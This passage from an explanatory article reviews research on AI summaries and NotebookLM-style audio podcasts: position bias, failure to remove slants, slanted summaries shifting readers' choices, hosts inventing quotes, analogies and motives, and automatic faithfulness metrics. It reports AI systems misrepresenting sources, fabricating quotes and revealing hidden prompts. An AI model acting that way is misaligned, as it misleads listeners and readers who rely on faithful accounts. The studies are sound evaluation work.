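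Small shifts matter more if they all go the same way. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues studied models that edit people's social media posts before publication. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, the models systematically altered the direction of posts on contested topics. One edited post would have little influence, but the same slight change in thousands of posts could mislead readers about what other people think.

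### What models miss in long documents

The texts in Alessa and colleagues' test were short enough to read in a few minutes. With longer inputs, models often neglect the middle, a problem that Nelson Liu and colleagues identified in 2024 and called "lost in the middle". *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) recounts that models did best when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the input and much worse when it was in between. One proposed cause is that attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token influences the next one, gives extra weight to tokens at either end whether or not they are relevant.

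*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) notes that many models ignore material from the middle of a source when they summarise it. A specific question at least indicates what to look for there, but a request for a summary does not. A summary of a debate could therefore leave out the people who spoke halfway through, even if they made the strongest arguments. Every remaining sentence could be accurate, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that anyone was missing.

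The order of documents can matter in the same way. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets in different dialects could favour whichever group's tweets came first. A lawyer might therefore get a different summary by uploading the claimant's papers before the defendant's rather than after. Running the request again with the order reversed is a quick way to check.

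*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, and that the pattern depends on the task and the length of the input. The pattern also changes as a text approaches the maximum length a model can accept, according to the title of *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025). A company can't assume that a tool that handles 20-page reports well will treat every part of a 300-page report equally.

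Newer models may have less of this problem. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in five languages. It found almost no position bias in models that reason at length before answering, and telling a model to reason step by step also reduced the bias. But the tests used multiple-choice and multi-document tasks rather than summaries. Reasoning helps a model find the correct answer wherever it is, but a summary has no single correct answer, so the benefit may not carry over. Reasoning models also had some of the higher hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard, so choosing one to improve coverage could lead to more unsupported claims.

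### Asking a model to remove a slant

If models can change emphasis by accident, a user might hope that they could also correct it on request. Yi Liu (2026), in *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, tested this on 60 news articles. Another model, GLM-5.2, rewrote each article to favour or disfavour someone in it while keeping the facts the same. It used three methods:

- loaded wording
- agency, meaning who appears as the subject of a sentence, as in "The firm sacked 200 workers" rather than "Two hundred workers lost their jobs"
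- the order of information

With three strengths of each, this produced 540 slanted articles. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen-Plus and Kimi-K2.6 then tried to identify the slant in each article and write a more neutral version. They kept most of the facts, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but reversed very few of the slanting edits.

| Model | Wording edits reversed | Agency edits reversed | Order edits reversed |
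|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | 7.8% | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4.1% | 9.1% | 3.8% |

Even when models correctly identified both the method and the direction of the slant, they reversed only 7.1% of the edits. In one case, DeepSeek recognised that the order favoured someone but didn't change it. Switching on the models' reasoning modes made little difference. Kimi was the best at recognising a slant, but it also reported a slant in 75% of the unaltered articles, compared with 17% for DeepSeek and 25% for Qwen.

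The scoring may be too strict, because a model that neutralised an article in a different way might score poorly. A faithful rewrite of a slanted article should also keep the slant. But someone who asks for a neutral version is likely to get most of the facts in much the same order and may wrongly assume the slant has gone. The results also suggest that a second model would be a poor check on whether a summary has changed the emphasis.

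### How slanted summaries affect readers' choices

Alessa and colleagues tested whether altered summaries change what people would buy. They selected products, such as headsets, headlamps and radios, for which a model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary. Seventy people read either the original reviews or the summaries. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The summaries also raised the price participants were willing to pay by 4.5%.

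UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers are "32% more likely to buy" after reading a chatbot's summary, and the paper's abstract gives the same figure. The gap is 32 percentage points, an increase of about 62% on the original 52%. The experiment shows that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but the figure doesn't apply to chatbot summaries in general, because the researchers deliberately chose extreme changes. In the first version of the study, only about 4% of each model's review summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would probably put buyers off.

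Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, separated the effect of a summary's slant from that of its position. They took Amazon's AI summaries for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags, and wrote opposite versions that mentioned the same features, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for example. The 278 participants read the seller's description, then a summary and four customer reviews in either order. After each step, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it for a friend on five-point scales.

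On average, a summary moved attitudes 0.64 points in the direction of its own slant, but the effect depended heavily on whether people read it before or after the reviews. The paper's estimates imply that a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points if people read it first and by about 0.6 if they read it afterwards. Positive summaries raised attitudes by only about 0.3 and 0.2 points, perhaps because the seller's description had already made the products look good. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second, and when they contradicted the summary, people moved further towards the reviews.

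This is reassuring only if people read the reviews, and shopping and search sites often put the AI summary first. Participants also underestimated the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28%. The effects on real shoppers may be smaller, because real Amazon summaries are usually more measured than these reversed ones and participants spent no money on their imaginary purchase for a friend.

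Slanted summaries can influence opinions on public issues too. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on one of four debated health topics, with an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no summary. Compared with no summary, each version moved attitudes in the direction of its slant by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. The summaries that emphasised harms also reduced support for related policies and intention to act, but those that emphasised benefits had no clear effect on either. Part of the change may have come from the extra information rather than the slant, but the opposite shifts in attitude show that the choice of what to include mattered.

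Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports an experiment in which AI summaries of history shifted readers' political opinions even though the facts were correct. A summary can also mislead by giving each side equal space. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated discussion threads with AI summaries. According to Wang and colleagues, the summaries led people to see polarised threads as balanced. This could happen if 90 commenters oppose a plan, 10 support it and the summary gives each side one sentence. Showing the percentages who agreed and disagreed would correct that impression, but in the experiment it also made people more likely to side with the majority.

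## Podcasts and audio overviews

A podcast made from a document can have every fault a written summary can. It also has to sound like a conversation, so a model must write questions, reactions and jokes that the document doesn't contain, and synthetic voices add a tone. Listeners have trouble noticing departures from the document, because audio has no footnotes and checking a sentence means finding it again in a ten-minute recording.

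### From document to audio

In Straight Arrow's *When AI converts news to audio, tone and truth can shift*, Parsa Hejabi, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Southern California, describes how an AI system turns news into audio. The system extracts the main information, ranks it, writes a script and converts the script to speech. Each step can introduce its own errors.

Extraction can lose or garble information before the system writes the script. In *AI-generated podcasts*, the media scholar Jill Walker Rettberg describes giving NotebookLM the public papers of a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen, in Norway. One host announced a visit to the humanities department at "name of university, redacted to protect privacy". Rettberg suggests that the system may have translated and redacted the papers first, then written the script from that version. The mention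 of a redaction then gave the conversation the tone of an exposé, and the hosts promised a different story from the one in the headlines.

An audio overview can mislead listeners by giving a minor point too much weight. For Scientific American's *Will AI Audio Replace Podcasts?* (2024), the linguist Emily Bender listened to a NotebookLM podcast about one of her papers, an update on a project that had run for 20 years. The hosts treated the paper's small case study of Paresi-Haliti, a Brazilian language, as a major experiment. Even if they got every detail of the case study right, a listener would have come away with the wrong idea of what the paper was about.

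The script step connects the chosen points, and the model can invent a lot of material in doing so. When discussing the Norwegian faculty's budget, the hosts described its income as a pie chart with a big slice of "tuition dollars" and a smaller one of government funding. Public universities in Norway charge European students no tuition and get most of their income from the government. The hosts had described an American university, presumably because the model had learned far more about those.

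Rettberg also uploaded a PDF of one blank page and generated 20 podcasts from it. Some of the hosts read out what seem to be the system's instructions, including one to supply a detail or quote that listeners would find "memorable or surprising". In another podcast, a host supplied such a quote: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance." The instruction could cause similar problems with dull documents, which people upload more often than blank pages.

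In an interview quoted by Willison (2024) in *NotebookLM's automatically generated podcasts are surprisingly effective*, Steven Johnson, the editorial director of Google Labs, describes the script step in more detail. The system writes and revises an outline, writes a full script, then critiques the script and revises it in response. Finally, it adds what Johnson calls "disfluencies", the pauses, "likes" and banter of ordinary speech. The critique could catch unsupported claims, but Johnson doesn't say whether it looks for them.

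In the last step, a speech model turns the script into audio. Willison thinks NotebookLM used SoundStorm, a Google system that needs only a script and a short sample of each voice. Mispronounced names and terms come from this step. Hejabi warns that voice, pacing and music can also add an emotional framing that the source lacks.

### What a conversation needs that a summary doesn't

A summary can consist entirely of statements from its source, but a podcast script needs other material, because two hosts who only took turns reading out findings wouldn't seem to be talking to each other. The invented lines below could all appear in a podcast about the asthma study.

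| Part of the conversation | Invented line | What a listener may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "So why are doctors still using the old drugs?" | Drug X is better than existing treatments. |
| Reaction | "Wow, that's a huge difference." | The effect was large. |
| Analogy | "It's like finally switching off a car alarm that wakes you every night." | The drug stops the symptoms completely. |
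| Closing reflection | "Imagine a world where nobody loses sleep to asthma." | The drug could help everyone who has asthma. |

The study supports none of these conclusions. But the question contains no direct claim, and the closing line is only an invitation for the listener to imagine something, so a check for false statements could pass both.

NotebookLM's hosts constantly interrupt each other with "right", "yeah" and "exactly". When one host states a finding and the other says "exactly", it sounds as if two people have considered the evidence and agree, although one model wrote both parts. The hosts can also talk as if they had lives of their own. In one of the blank-page podcasts, a host told a story about walking past a friend while looking at a phone. This was the only such anecdote Rettberg found, and it did no harm, but a host who claimed to have tried drug X could mislead listeners.

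NotebookLM's podcasts almost always include analogies, because Google instructs it to use them. Allison Parshall, an editor at Scientific American, got one every time NotebookLM made a podcast from a scientific paper, and found them "almost right". Analogies can be the most useful part of a podcast for beginners, but beginners are also the least able to tell where a comparison stops being accurate.

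The hosts go beyond the document in the closing reflection because they have to say what it all means. An academic who made podcasts from three of their own articles reports in *Teaching & AI* that the invented parts seemed to tend toward a happy ending, a life lesson or at least a practical suggestion. Many good papers end with none of these. A trial may show only that a treatment didn't work, or it may be inconclusive.

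In NotebookLM's default format, two hosts switch fairly randomly between explaining and asking, and speak for almost equal amounts of time. Listeners therefore can't use the hosts' roles to judge which remarks come from the document. In a traditional interview, they can assume that the expert's answers do and that the interviewer's remarks may not.

### Why the hosts are so casual

Google designed the hosts to be entertaining. In the launch announcement, *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources*, Wang (2024) promised "engaging discussions with one click". Johnson told Scientific American that the model is prompted to find the most interesting things in the source and bring them to life: "Make it interesting; whatever it is, make it interesting." Google also deliberately modelled the cheerful default tone on a great radio show. In Willison's extract, Johnson says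 the hosts hesitate and banter because "you cannot listen to two robots talking to each other".

Google still promises objectivity "rather than subjective opinions from the AI hosts" on its current help page, *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*. A casual tone doesn't always conflict with objectivity. "So, um, it may help some patients" can be both casual and faithful. But the most interesting point in a paper often isn't the most important one, and a host who calls a result amazing is giving an opinion.

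Johnson seems to accept this. For the most factual answer a language model can give, he recommends NotebookLM's text features, which cite their sources. He describes the audio as more entertaining and perhaps "a little bit looser", which is more candid than the help page. Google may have changed the prompt since he spoke in 2024, and there is some sign that it included an instruction to be balanced even then. When one user got the hosts to discuss their instructions, they mentioned "maintaining a neutral stance" on controversial topics. That detail may be invented, however, since a model's account of its prompt isn't reliable.

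Users can avoid some of these pressures by choosing another format. "The Brief" has a single speaker who gives the main points in under two minutes, with no second host to react. "The Debate" may add a different distortion, because a formal debate needs two sides and many documents support only one. None of the NotebookLM studies described below compared the formats.

### Grading podcasts turn by turn

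The largest test of faithfulness in podcasts used scripts from ordinary language models instead of Google's product. Dutta and colleagues collected 1,500 documents of 2 to 50 pages, 300 each from academic papers, Indian legal documents, government policy reports, company annual reports and medical papers. They had five 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and three sizes of Qwen2.5) write scripts in which a host asks questions and an expert answers.

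GPT-4o then graded every turn (one speaker's uninterrupted contribution) from 1 to 5 for how well the document supported it. In the human graders' version of the scale, 5 means the document explicitly supports everything in the turn, and 4 allows very minor inferences. A turn gets 3 if it mixes supported and unsupported material, and 1 if it contradicts the document or is unrelated to it. A podcast's score is the average of its turns' grades.

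GPT-4o's own scripts scored highest, with an average of 3.89, followed by the middle-sized Qwen model's at 3.75. The paper reports only averages, so it doesn't show how common serious errors were. GPT-4o's average would be 3.89 if 89% of turns scored 4 and the rest scored 3, which would mean many small departures from the source but few serious errors. It would also be 3.89 if about 28% of turns were entirely unsupported and scored 1, while the rest scored 5.

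Across the five models, academic papers had the lowest average score (3.38) and policy documents the highest (4.05). The researchers suggest that a model's prior knowledge affects how closely it keeps to a document. A model that has learned a lot about a research topic has more to add, as when NotebookLM's hosts brought ChatGPT into a discussion of a 2017 paper. But the study didn't test this explanation, and models have presumably also learned a lot about government policy.

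The models ranked differently on coverage. GPT-4o averaged 4.81, the largest Qwen model 4.37 and Llama only 2.75. Among the five fields, coverage was lowest for legal documents, at 3.67, and highest for medical papers, at 4.13. A lawyer who chose a model for its faithfulness alone might get a podcast that is accurate about a judgment but leaves out much of the reasoning.

GPT-4o graded its own scripts in this study, which could bias the scores. However, Qwen2.5 72B also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own when it was the judge. Ten students also graded 328 turns and agreed with each other well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69). GPT-4o's grades had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs, higher than several older automatic measures.

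Questions are harder to grade for faithfulness than answers. In a dialogue based on an environmental science handout about recycling and BPA, a chemical found in some plastics, the host asked the expert to explain why understanding human impacts on the environment is "so important". Dutta and colleagues present this as an ungrounded turn that their repair method corrected. But the question contains very little factual content, and most listeners would take it as an invitation for the expert to talk.

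The strict grade can be defended, since the researchers objected that the conversation drifted from the handout to the environment in general, and the host's question caused that drift. A question can also assume something false, like the invented one about doctors and the old drugs. A fairer rule might be to grade a question on what it assumes and on whether it can be answered from the document. The host's question would then lose marks only if the handout didn't explain why human impacts matter.

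The choice of rule could affect the main results, because the averages combine both speakers. If the experts' turns averaged 4.5 and the hosts' averaged 3.3, a podcast with equal numbers of expert and host turns would score 3.9, even though nearly all its information came from the document. Separate scores for hosts and experts would show how much of the shortfall comes from conversation and how much from false information.

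The researchers graded transcripts, so the scores do not reflect how the podcasts would sound. The scores also do not measure NotebookLM, which has its own instructions and runs on different models.

### What the authors of scientific papers heard

People who know a source well can notice errors that a general grader would miss. A team led by Philip Moons at the University of Leuven used NotebookLM to make podcasts from ten papers in a cardiovascular nursing journal, then sent each podcast to an author of the paper without revealing that AI had made it. Most of the authors thought the podcasts were reliable, and half were surprised to learn that the hosts weren't human (European Society of Cardiology, 2025).

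Some authors found inaccuracies, missing context and misused medical terms. Optics and Photonics News' *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication* describes a podcast that confused managing heart failure with diagnosing it. Others disliked hype such as "amazing" and "groundbreaking", and one considered only 80% of the material relevant.

Hiding the podcasts' origin was a good idea, because people who know a machine made a podcast may listen for mistakes. But the study covered only ten papers, and the researchers had to remake two of the podcasts before sending them out. Authors may also judge a programme leniently when it praises their work, although some of these authors objected to the praise.

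Ian Flynn and Sean Peters, who study volcanoes on Mars, checked AI-generated podcasts of three papers in their field: a five-page letter, a 29-page research paper and a 23-page review. According to Pittwire's *AI-generated 'podcasts' are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher*, they liked the plain language and found the analogies "fairly accurate and creative". But all three podcasts contained errors, always at the end. The letter identified a small volcanic feature, and the hosts went from there to liquid water and the possibility of life on Mars, which were not among the letter's conclusions.

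Parshall had a similar experience with a dense physics paper about nuclear clocks, which she had just reported on. The podcast oversimplified the paper but got the main points right for about the first two-thirds. Then the hosts turned to the implications, which they called "Einstein stuff", and talked nonsense for two minutes.

Errors may collect at the end because the hosts need a closing reflection. The early part of a podcast can draw on the paper's methods and results, but the hosts finish with what it all means, and a cautious paper contains little about that. Another possible explanation is that models lose track of the source as a script gets longer. Asking for podcasts of the same length that end with the study's limitations could help distinguish the two. If the closing reflection is the cause, the errors should mostly disappear. This hasn't been tested, and four podcasts are thin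 evidence for a general rule, but a listener who can check only part of an episode should probably start with the last few minutes.

The choice of tool also matters. WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* (2025) compares two podcasts of the same article. NotebookLM's captured all the major themes. The review rates the other, from the paper-sharing site Academia.edu, poorly, partly because it introduced its synthetic host as the company's chief executive and didn't tell listeners that AI had made it. This attribution error is about the speaker rather than the source, but it could make listeners trust the podcast more than they should.

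### Accurate but misleading

*Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts* (Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a class in which pharmacy students at the University of Florida read trials of treatments for urinary tract infections and presented one to a small group. They then listened to a short NotebookLM podcast about the same trial. Staff asked them whether the podcast was accurate, whether it was misleading and whether it had left out anything important.

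| Question | Yes | No | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? (230 responses) | 169 (73%) | 9 (4%) | 52 (23%) |
| Misleading? (217 responses) | 70 (32%) | 125 (58%) | 22 (10%) |
| Omitted important information? (218 responses) | 168 (77%) | not stated | not stated |

Seventy students called the podcast misleading but only nine called it inaccurate, so at least 61 found it misleading without calling it inaccurate. They may have noticed missing or overemphasised information rather than false statements. The high figure for omissions is consistent with this, although staff had chosen the short setting, and any short podcast about a clinical trial will leave out details that a pharmacist cares about.

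The share of students who found the podcast misleading ranged from 20% for a trial of a food supplement to 48% for one that compared anti-inflammatory drugs with antibiotics. The second was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether one treatment is worse than another by no more than an acceptable margin. Such results are easy to misstate because "not much worse" can become "just as good" in casual conversation. The researchers couldn't establish why the shares differed, but they note that students' prior knowledge of how to treat these infections may have influenced their judgments.

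These percentages reflect the opinions of beginners and can't be treated as error rates, because nobody checked whether the faults the students reported were real. The questions may have prompted some of the complaints. The paper also dates the class to August 2024, a month before Google launched the podcast feature, so it's unclear which version of NotebookLM produced the audio the students heard.

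### Journalists review their own stories

In August 2026, Straight Arrow asked four journalists to review NotebookLM podcasts of their own stories. Three reported changes in content, emphasis or tone.

Gabriela Flores had written about the New York mayor's approach to two infrastructure projects. The podcast focused on one of them and, Flores said, "sort of took the perspective of the protesters". It described part of Queens as isolated, which Flores said was untrue, and compared one of the options to "pouring concrete over a time capsule". It also suggested reasons for the mayor's choice that weren't in the article, such as noise complaints and the appeal of a quick fix. This is probably the most serious of these errors, because listeners would have mistaken a guess about a politician's motives for Flores's reporting.

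Miranda Dunlap's story was about a community that had fought a flood-relief plan. It mentioned that homeowners had paid for repairs themselves, and the podcast's hosts responded with a tangent about disaster insurance being a scam. They also explained how flooding works, which the story hadn't done. That material may have been correct, but Dunlap couldn't be sure without checking it, and concluded that the podcast wouldn't save much time.

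The third story, from the technology site 404 Media, reported that people were using AI to make pornography of the Vatican's new cartoon mascot. The reporter complained that the podcast ridiculed the Church, which the article hadn't done, and took about four minutes to reach the main point. A news story normally puts its main point first so that a reader can stop at any time. If a podcast builds suspense instead, someone who stops listening after three minutes may have learned almost nothing.

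Jess Craig, an epidemiologist who reports on health for Straight Arrow, was impressed by the podcast's treatment of a story about how parents make decisions on vaccines, which Craig had picked for its nuance. Craig thought the podcast represented each interviewee's position without steering the listener. Craig also liked a comparison it included, in which the immune system is a "sleepy security guard" and part of the vaccine is a siren. Like the time capsule, the comparison was an unsupported addition, but it explained a concept instead of judging somebody's decision.

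We cannot know how much of the contrast was luck, because there was only one podcast per story and NotebookLM can produce quite different episodes from the same document. Still, the reviews suggest that the hosts' tone is not consistently positive or negative. Johnson described a positive default in 2024, but two of these podcasts made bad news sound worse. The hosts made the material more dramatic in those two podcasts, as they did with the "groundbreaking" nursing papers.

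### The Washington Post's podcasts

In December 2025, The Washington Post added AI podcasts to its app and let users choose the topics, lengths and hosts. Tani (2025), in *'Iterate through'*, reports that in three rounds of testing before the launch, staff judged between 68% and 84% of the scripts unpublishable. The internal review concluded that small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much, but the product team recommended launching anyway, with a label warning of possible errors.

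The testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, because the company wanted as full a list of problems as possible. The failure rate therefore overstates how many scripts were clearly unfit to publish. It also doesn't show how much of each script was wrong, since a newspaper can rightly reject a script for one bad sentence even if most of the others are correct.

Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reports that after the launch, staff found mispronunciations, invented quotes, quotes attributed to the wrong person and added commentary. In some cases the podcast presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's position. Audio makes this mistake more likely because listeners can't hear quotation marks. An article can quote a senator saying "TikTok is dangerous" and name the senator afterwards. If a host reads out the same words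 without an introduction, they sound like the opinion of the host, who in this case spoke for The Washington Post.

The Post said that the podcasts were in beta and that testing products with users was a normal way to develop them. That defence, though reasonable for an app's layout, is harder to accept for invented quotes, which several people in the newsroom said would get a human journalist fired.

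### Popular with listeners

Several other studies examine whether people like AI podcasts or learn from them, so they can't show whether a podcast is faithful. *AI-Generated Podcasts as a Supplemental Pharmacology Learning Tool* found that medical students welcomed the format in a difficult course. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues (2026) had six Japanese physicians rate two podcasts on background, structure, usefulness and interest. The scores were mostly high, but the form had no question about whether the podcast matched the paper. Specialists in medical education warned that the podcast might seem oversimplified.

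To make the podcasts livelier, the researchers in that study had Gemini write fictional letters from listeners and fables about teaching, then uploaded these to NotebookLM along with the papers. The hosts could then discuss an invented letter and still be faithful to their sources. A listener who didn't know the letters were fictional might think a real doctor had written in.

A quiz comes closer to testing accuracy. In *AI-Generated Interactive Podcast vs Traditional Reading for Journal Club Preparation*, Hanson, Gabor and colleagues (2025) had 28 trainee doctors prepare for one discussion by reading a paper and for another by using a NotebookLM podcast and written briefing. The trainees averaged 4.2 out of 5 on a quiz after using NotebookLM and 3.9 after reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated their understanding of limitations and biases slightly lower with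 NotebookLM (3.1 against 3.4), but this difference could also be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that the podcast is no worse than reading for learning facts, but a small study that finds no significant difference can't establish this on its own. A five-question quiz also covers only a few points, so a doctor could get full marks and still believe something the hosts had made up. Because the trainees had a written briefing as well, they may have learned some of the facts from the text.

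Developers' tests have a similar gap. *PodEval* (2025) uses GPT-4 to score podcast scripts on qualities such as coherence and engagingness, and treats comparison with a reference text as infeasible because podcasts are supposed to offer original perspectives. *PodBench* (2026) supplies source documents but rewards scripts for engaging listeners through "deep analysis and emotional resonance", so a script could score higher by adding a moving story that isn't in the source. Dutta and colleagues point out that neither kind of evaluation explicitly checks a script against its source.

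### Whether the voice itself matters

In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested whether people treat the same uncertain information differently when a synthetic voice reads it aloud, though they didn't study podcasts. Participants received forecasts of the night's lowest temperature as speech, text or a chart. For each forecast, they decided whether to spend $1,000 of an imaginary budget on salting the roads or risk a $3,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was worth the money if the chance of a freeze was at least one in three. People trusted the spoken forecasts most, but sometimes took more risks with them.

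The follow-up, *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), tested six synthetic voices with 218 participants. Everyone saw a chart, but most participants' charts had no temperature scale, so they had to rely on a written or spoken description. Both descriptions used the same words, including hedges such as "might" and "could potentially". Speech again led to riskier decisions, but this time people didn't trust it more, and the choice of voice made little difference.

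These results suggest that speech can change what people do with a hedged statement even when no hedge is dropped. They may not apply to podcasts. The voice read a short forecast and slowed down for the numbers and hedges, whereas podcast hosts chat for ten minutes or more and have no particular reason to stress words like "may".

A host's delivery could also change how certain a claim sounds. Stokes and colleagues review research in which speakers seemed more confident when they spoke faster and more loudly, paused less and let their pitch fall. They note that the same cues work in synthetic speech. "It may help some patients" could therefore sound like a firm recommendation or a faint hope, and a transcript would not show the difference.

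NotebookLM adds hesitations to its hosts' speech, which might make them sound less sure. The hosts also often say things like "I think, you know", which sounds like a hedge but only imitates casual speech. A listener who hears "I think, you know, it may help some patients" can't tell that the "may" came from the researchers and the "I think" from the script. If the hosts use such phrases all the time, people may learn to ignore them and miss the real hedges too.

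Hesitations also help a synthetic voice pass as human. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people recordings of the kind used in phone scams, some of which had artificial breaths and stumbles. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. In the Belgian study, the authors who suspected AI cited a lack of "ums" as one clue. Flores took about three minutes to realise that the hosts weren't people.

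None of the podcast studies isolated the effect of the voice. Dutta and colleagues graded text, while the authors, students and journalists judged the words and the delivery together. To separate them, researchers could give one group an audio overview and another its transcript, then ask both groups how sure the original authors were and how widely the findings apply. Any difference in the answers would come from the audio.

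## How faithfulness is measured

A person can check a rewrite against its source sentence by sentence, as one researcher did with 40 chatbot answers about TikTok. That is too slow for thousands of podcast scripts, so researchers also use programs to score rewrites. These programs compare different things and therefore miss different faults, which the invented asthma study can illustrate. It reported that drug X was associated with fewer night-time symptoms in 84 adults with mild asthma over eight weeks, that the drug "may help some patients", and that six participants stopped because of headaches.

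### Word overlap

The simplest measures count shared words. ROUGE, long the standard for summaries, compares a summary with one that a person wrote. Other measures compare the summary with its source. Word precision, for example, is the share of the summary's words that also occur in the source.

"It may help some patients" omits the attribution but scores 100%, and "The authors say it will help some patients" changes "may" to "will" but scores 88%. A faithful paraphrase, "According to the researchers, a few people might benefit", scores 11%, because "the" is the only word it shares with the source. The sentence with the invented clause about relaxing the muscles around the airways still scores 79%, because only five of its 24 words are new.

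*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) points out that adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but leaves nearly all its words the same. BERTScore, a later measure, uses a language model to match words with similar meanings, so "might" can count as a match for "may". This helps with paraphrases, but in the paper's tests on one-sentence news summaries, BERTScore had almost no correlation with human judgments (0.03, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect).

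### Entailment

A text entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the text is. An entailment program takes two passages and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither.

These programs learned mostly from pairs of single sentences and do badly with whole documents. In an example from Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, one put the probability that a document entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although the last sentence had no support. The researchers then compared every summary sentence with every document sentence, kept the best match for each summary sentence and averaged the results:

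(0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.67

The 0.04 shows which sentence is unsupported. But comparing single sentences can miss support that is spread across several. For example, the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album came out could fail if the source gives his date of birth in one sentence and the release date in another.

In the asthma example, the clause about muscles should fail whether or not it is true. "Will help" should also fail, because "may help" doesn't imply it. The widened claim, "In people with asthma, drug X was associated with fewer night-time symptoms", is harder to judge. Adults with mild asthma are people with asthma, so the claim follows from the source if it means some people with asthma. It goes too far only if the reader takes it to mean people with asthma in general.

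### Questions and answers

In QAGS, a method by Wang, Cho and Lewis, one program writes questions about the summary and another answers them twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The score is the average similarity between the two sets of answers. For a report on a rugby match, one question was who had scored their first try of the season. The answer from the summary was Kevin Sinfield, but the answer from the article was Joel Moon, so the method detected and located the error.

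On longer news summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments, compared with 0.18 for a version of ROUGE. On one-sentence summaries, the correlation for QAGS was only 0.17.

For the asthma study, the question "What does drug X relax?" has an answer in the rewrite but not in the source, which shows that the rewrite added the claim. "Who had fewer night-time symptoms?" gives "people with asthma" from the rewrite and "84 adults with mild asthma" from the source. QAGS scores answers by their shared words, so this pair would get half marks. But "Who will it help?" gives "some patients" from both texts. QAGS builds its questions around names and noun phrases, so none of its questions has "may" or "will" as the answer, and it would miss a change from one to the other.

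A question written from the source, such as "Why did six participants stop?", could also reveal an omission. QuestEval, a later method, uses questions written from both the source and the summary. However, *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) found that QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors in a summary.

### Single claims

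A long sentence can be mostly right, so some methods split a text into single claims and check each one. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual formula:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

The sentence with the invented clause might yield five claims: the study had 84 adult participants, they had mild asthma, the drug was associated with fewer night-time symptoms, the study lasted eight weeks, and the drug relaxes the muscles around the airways. The source supports four of them, so the score is 0.8. If the program counted "84" and "adults" as separate claims, the score would rise to 0.83 without any change to the text.

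Splitting a rewrite into claims can also remove words that need checking. For example, "The authors say it may help some patients" could become "Drug X may help some patients", which drops the attribution before the check begins. A rewrite that had left out the attribution would produce the same claim and get the same score.

The table shows how these four methods would probably handle the five faults.

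| Fault | Word overlap | Entailment | Questions about the rewrite | Single claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Small drop in score | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Raised certainty | Misses | Should detect | Misses | Detects if the claim keeps "will" |
| Widened scope | Misses | Unreliable | Partly detects | Unreliable |
| Changed emphasis | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
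| Lost attribution | Misses | Unreliable | Misses | Usually misses |

All four miss the change of emphasis because none of them considers the order of the facts or how much space each one gets.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can look for any of the five faults if its instructions describe them. For example, a prompt could ask whether a reader of the rewrite would think headaches were the study's main finding, which counting supported claims would not reveal. The judge can also give reasons, which a person can check. However, the method needs access to a leading model and costs money for every query, according to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026).

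The results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. *HalluScan* has its judge check claims against the supplied text "and general knowledge", which mixes faithfulness with factuality. If drug X were a real medicine known to relax muscles, this judge might accept the invented clause.

A judge may rely on its own knowledge even when the prompt tells it to use only the source. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini documents altered to contradict well-known facts, each with one summary that matched the altered document and one that was true but unsupported by it. The model scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the documents were accurate. Such errors were still rare, and GPT-4o mini was the most robust of the six measures they tested. The problem would matter most for fiction, disputed claims and recent news.

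Judges also differ in strictness. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested short highlights written from hotel descriptions and reviews, found that some judging models marked too many errors and others too few.

### How closely the measures match people

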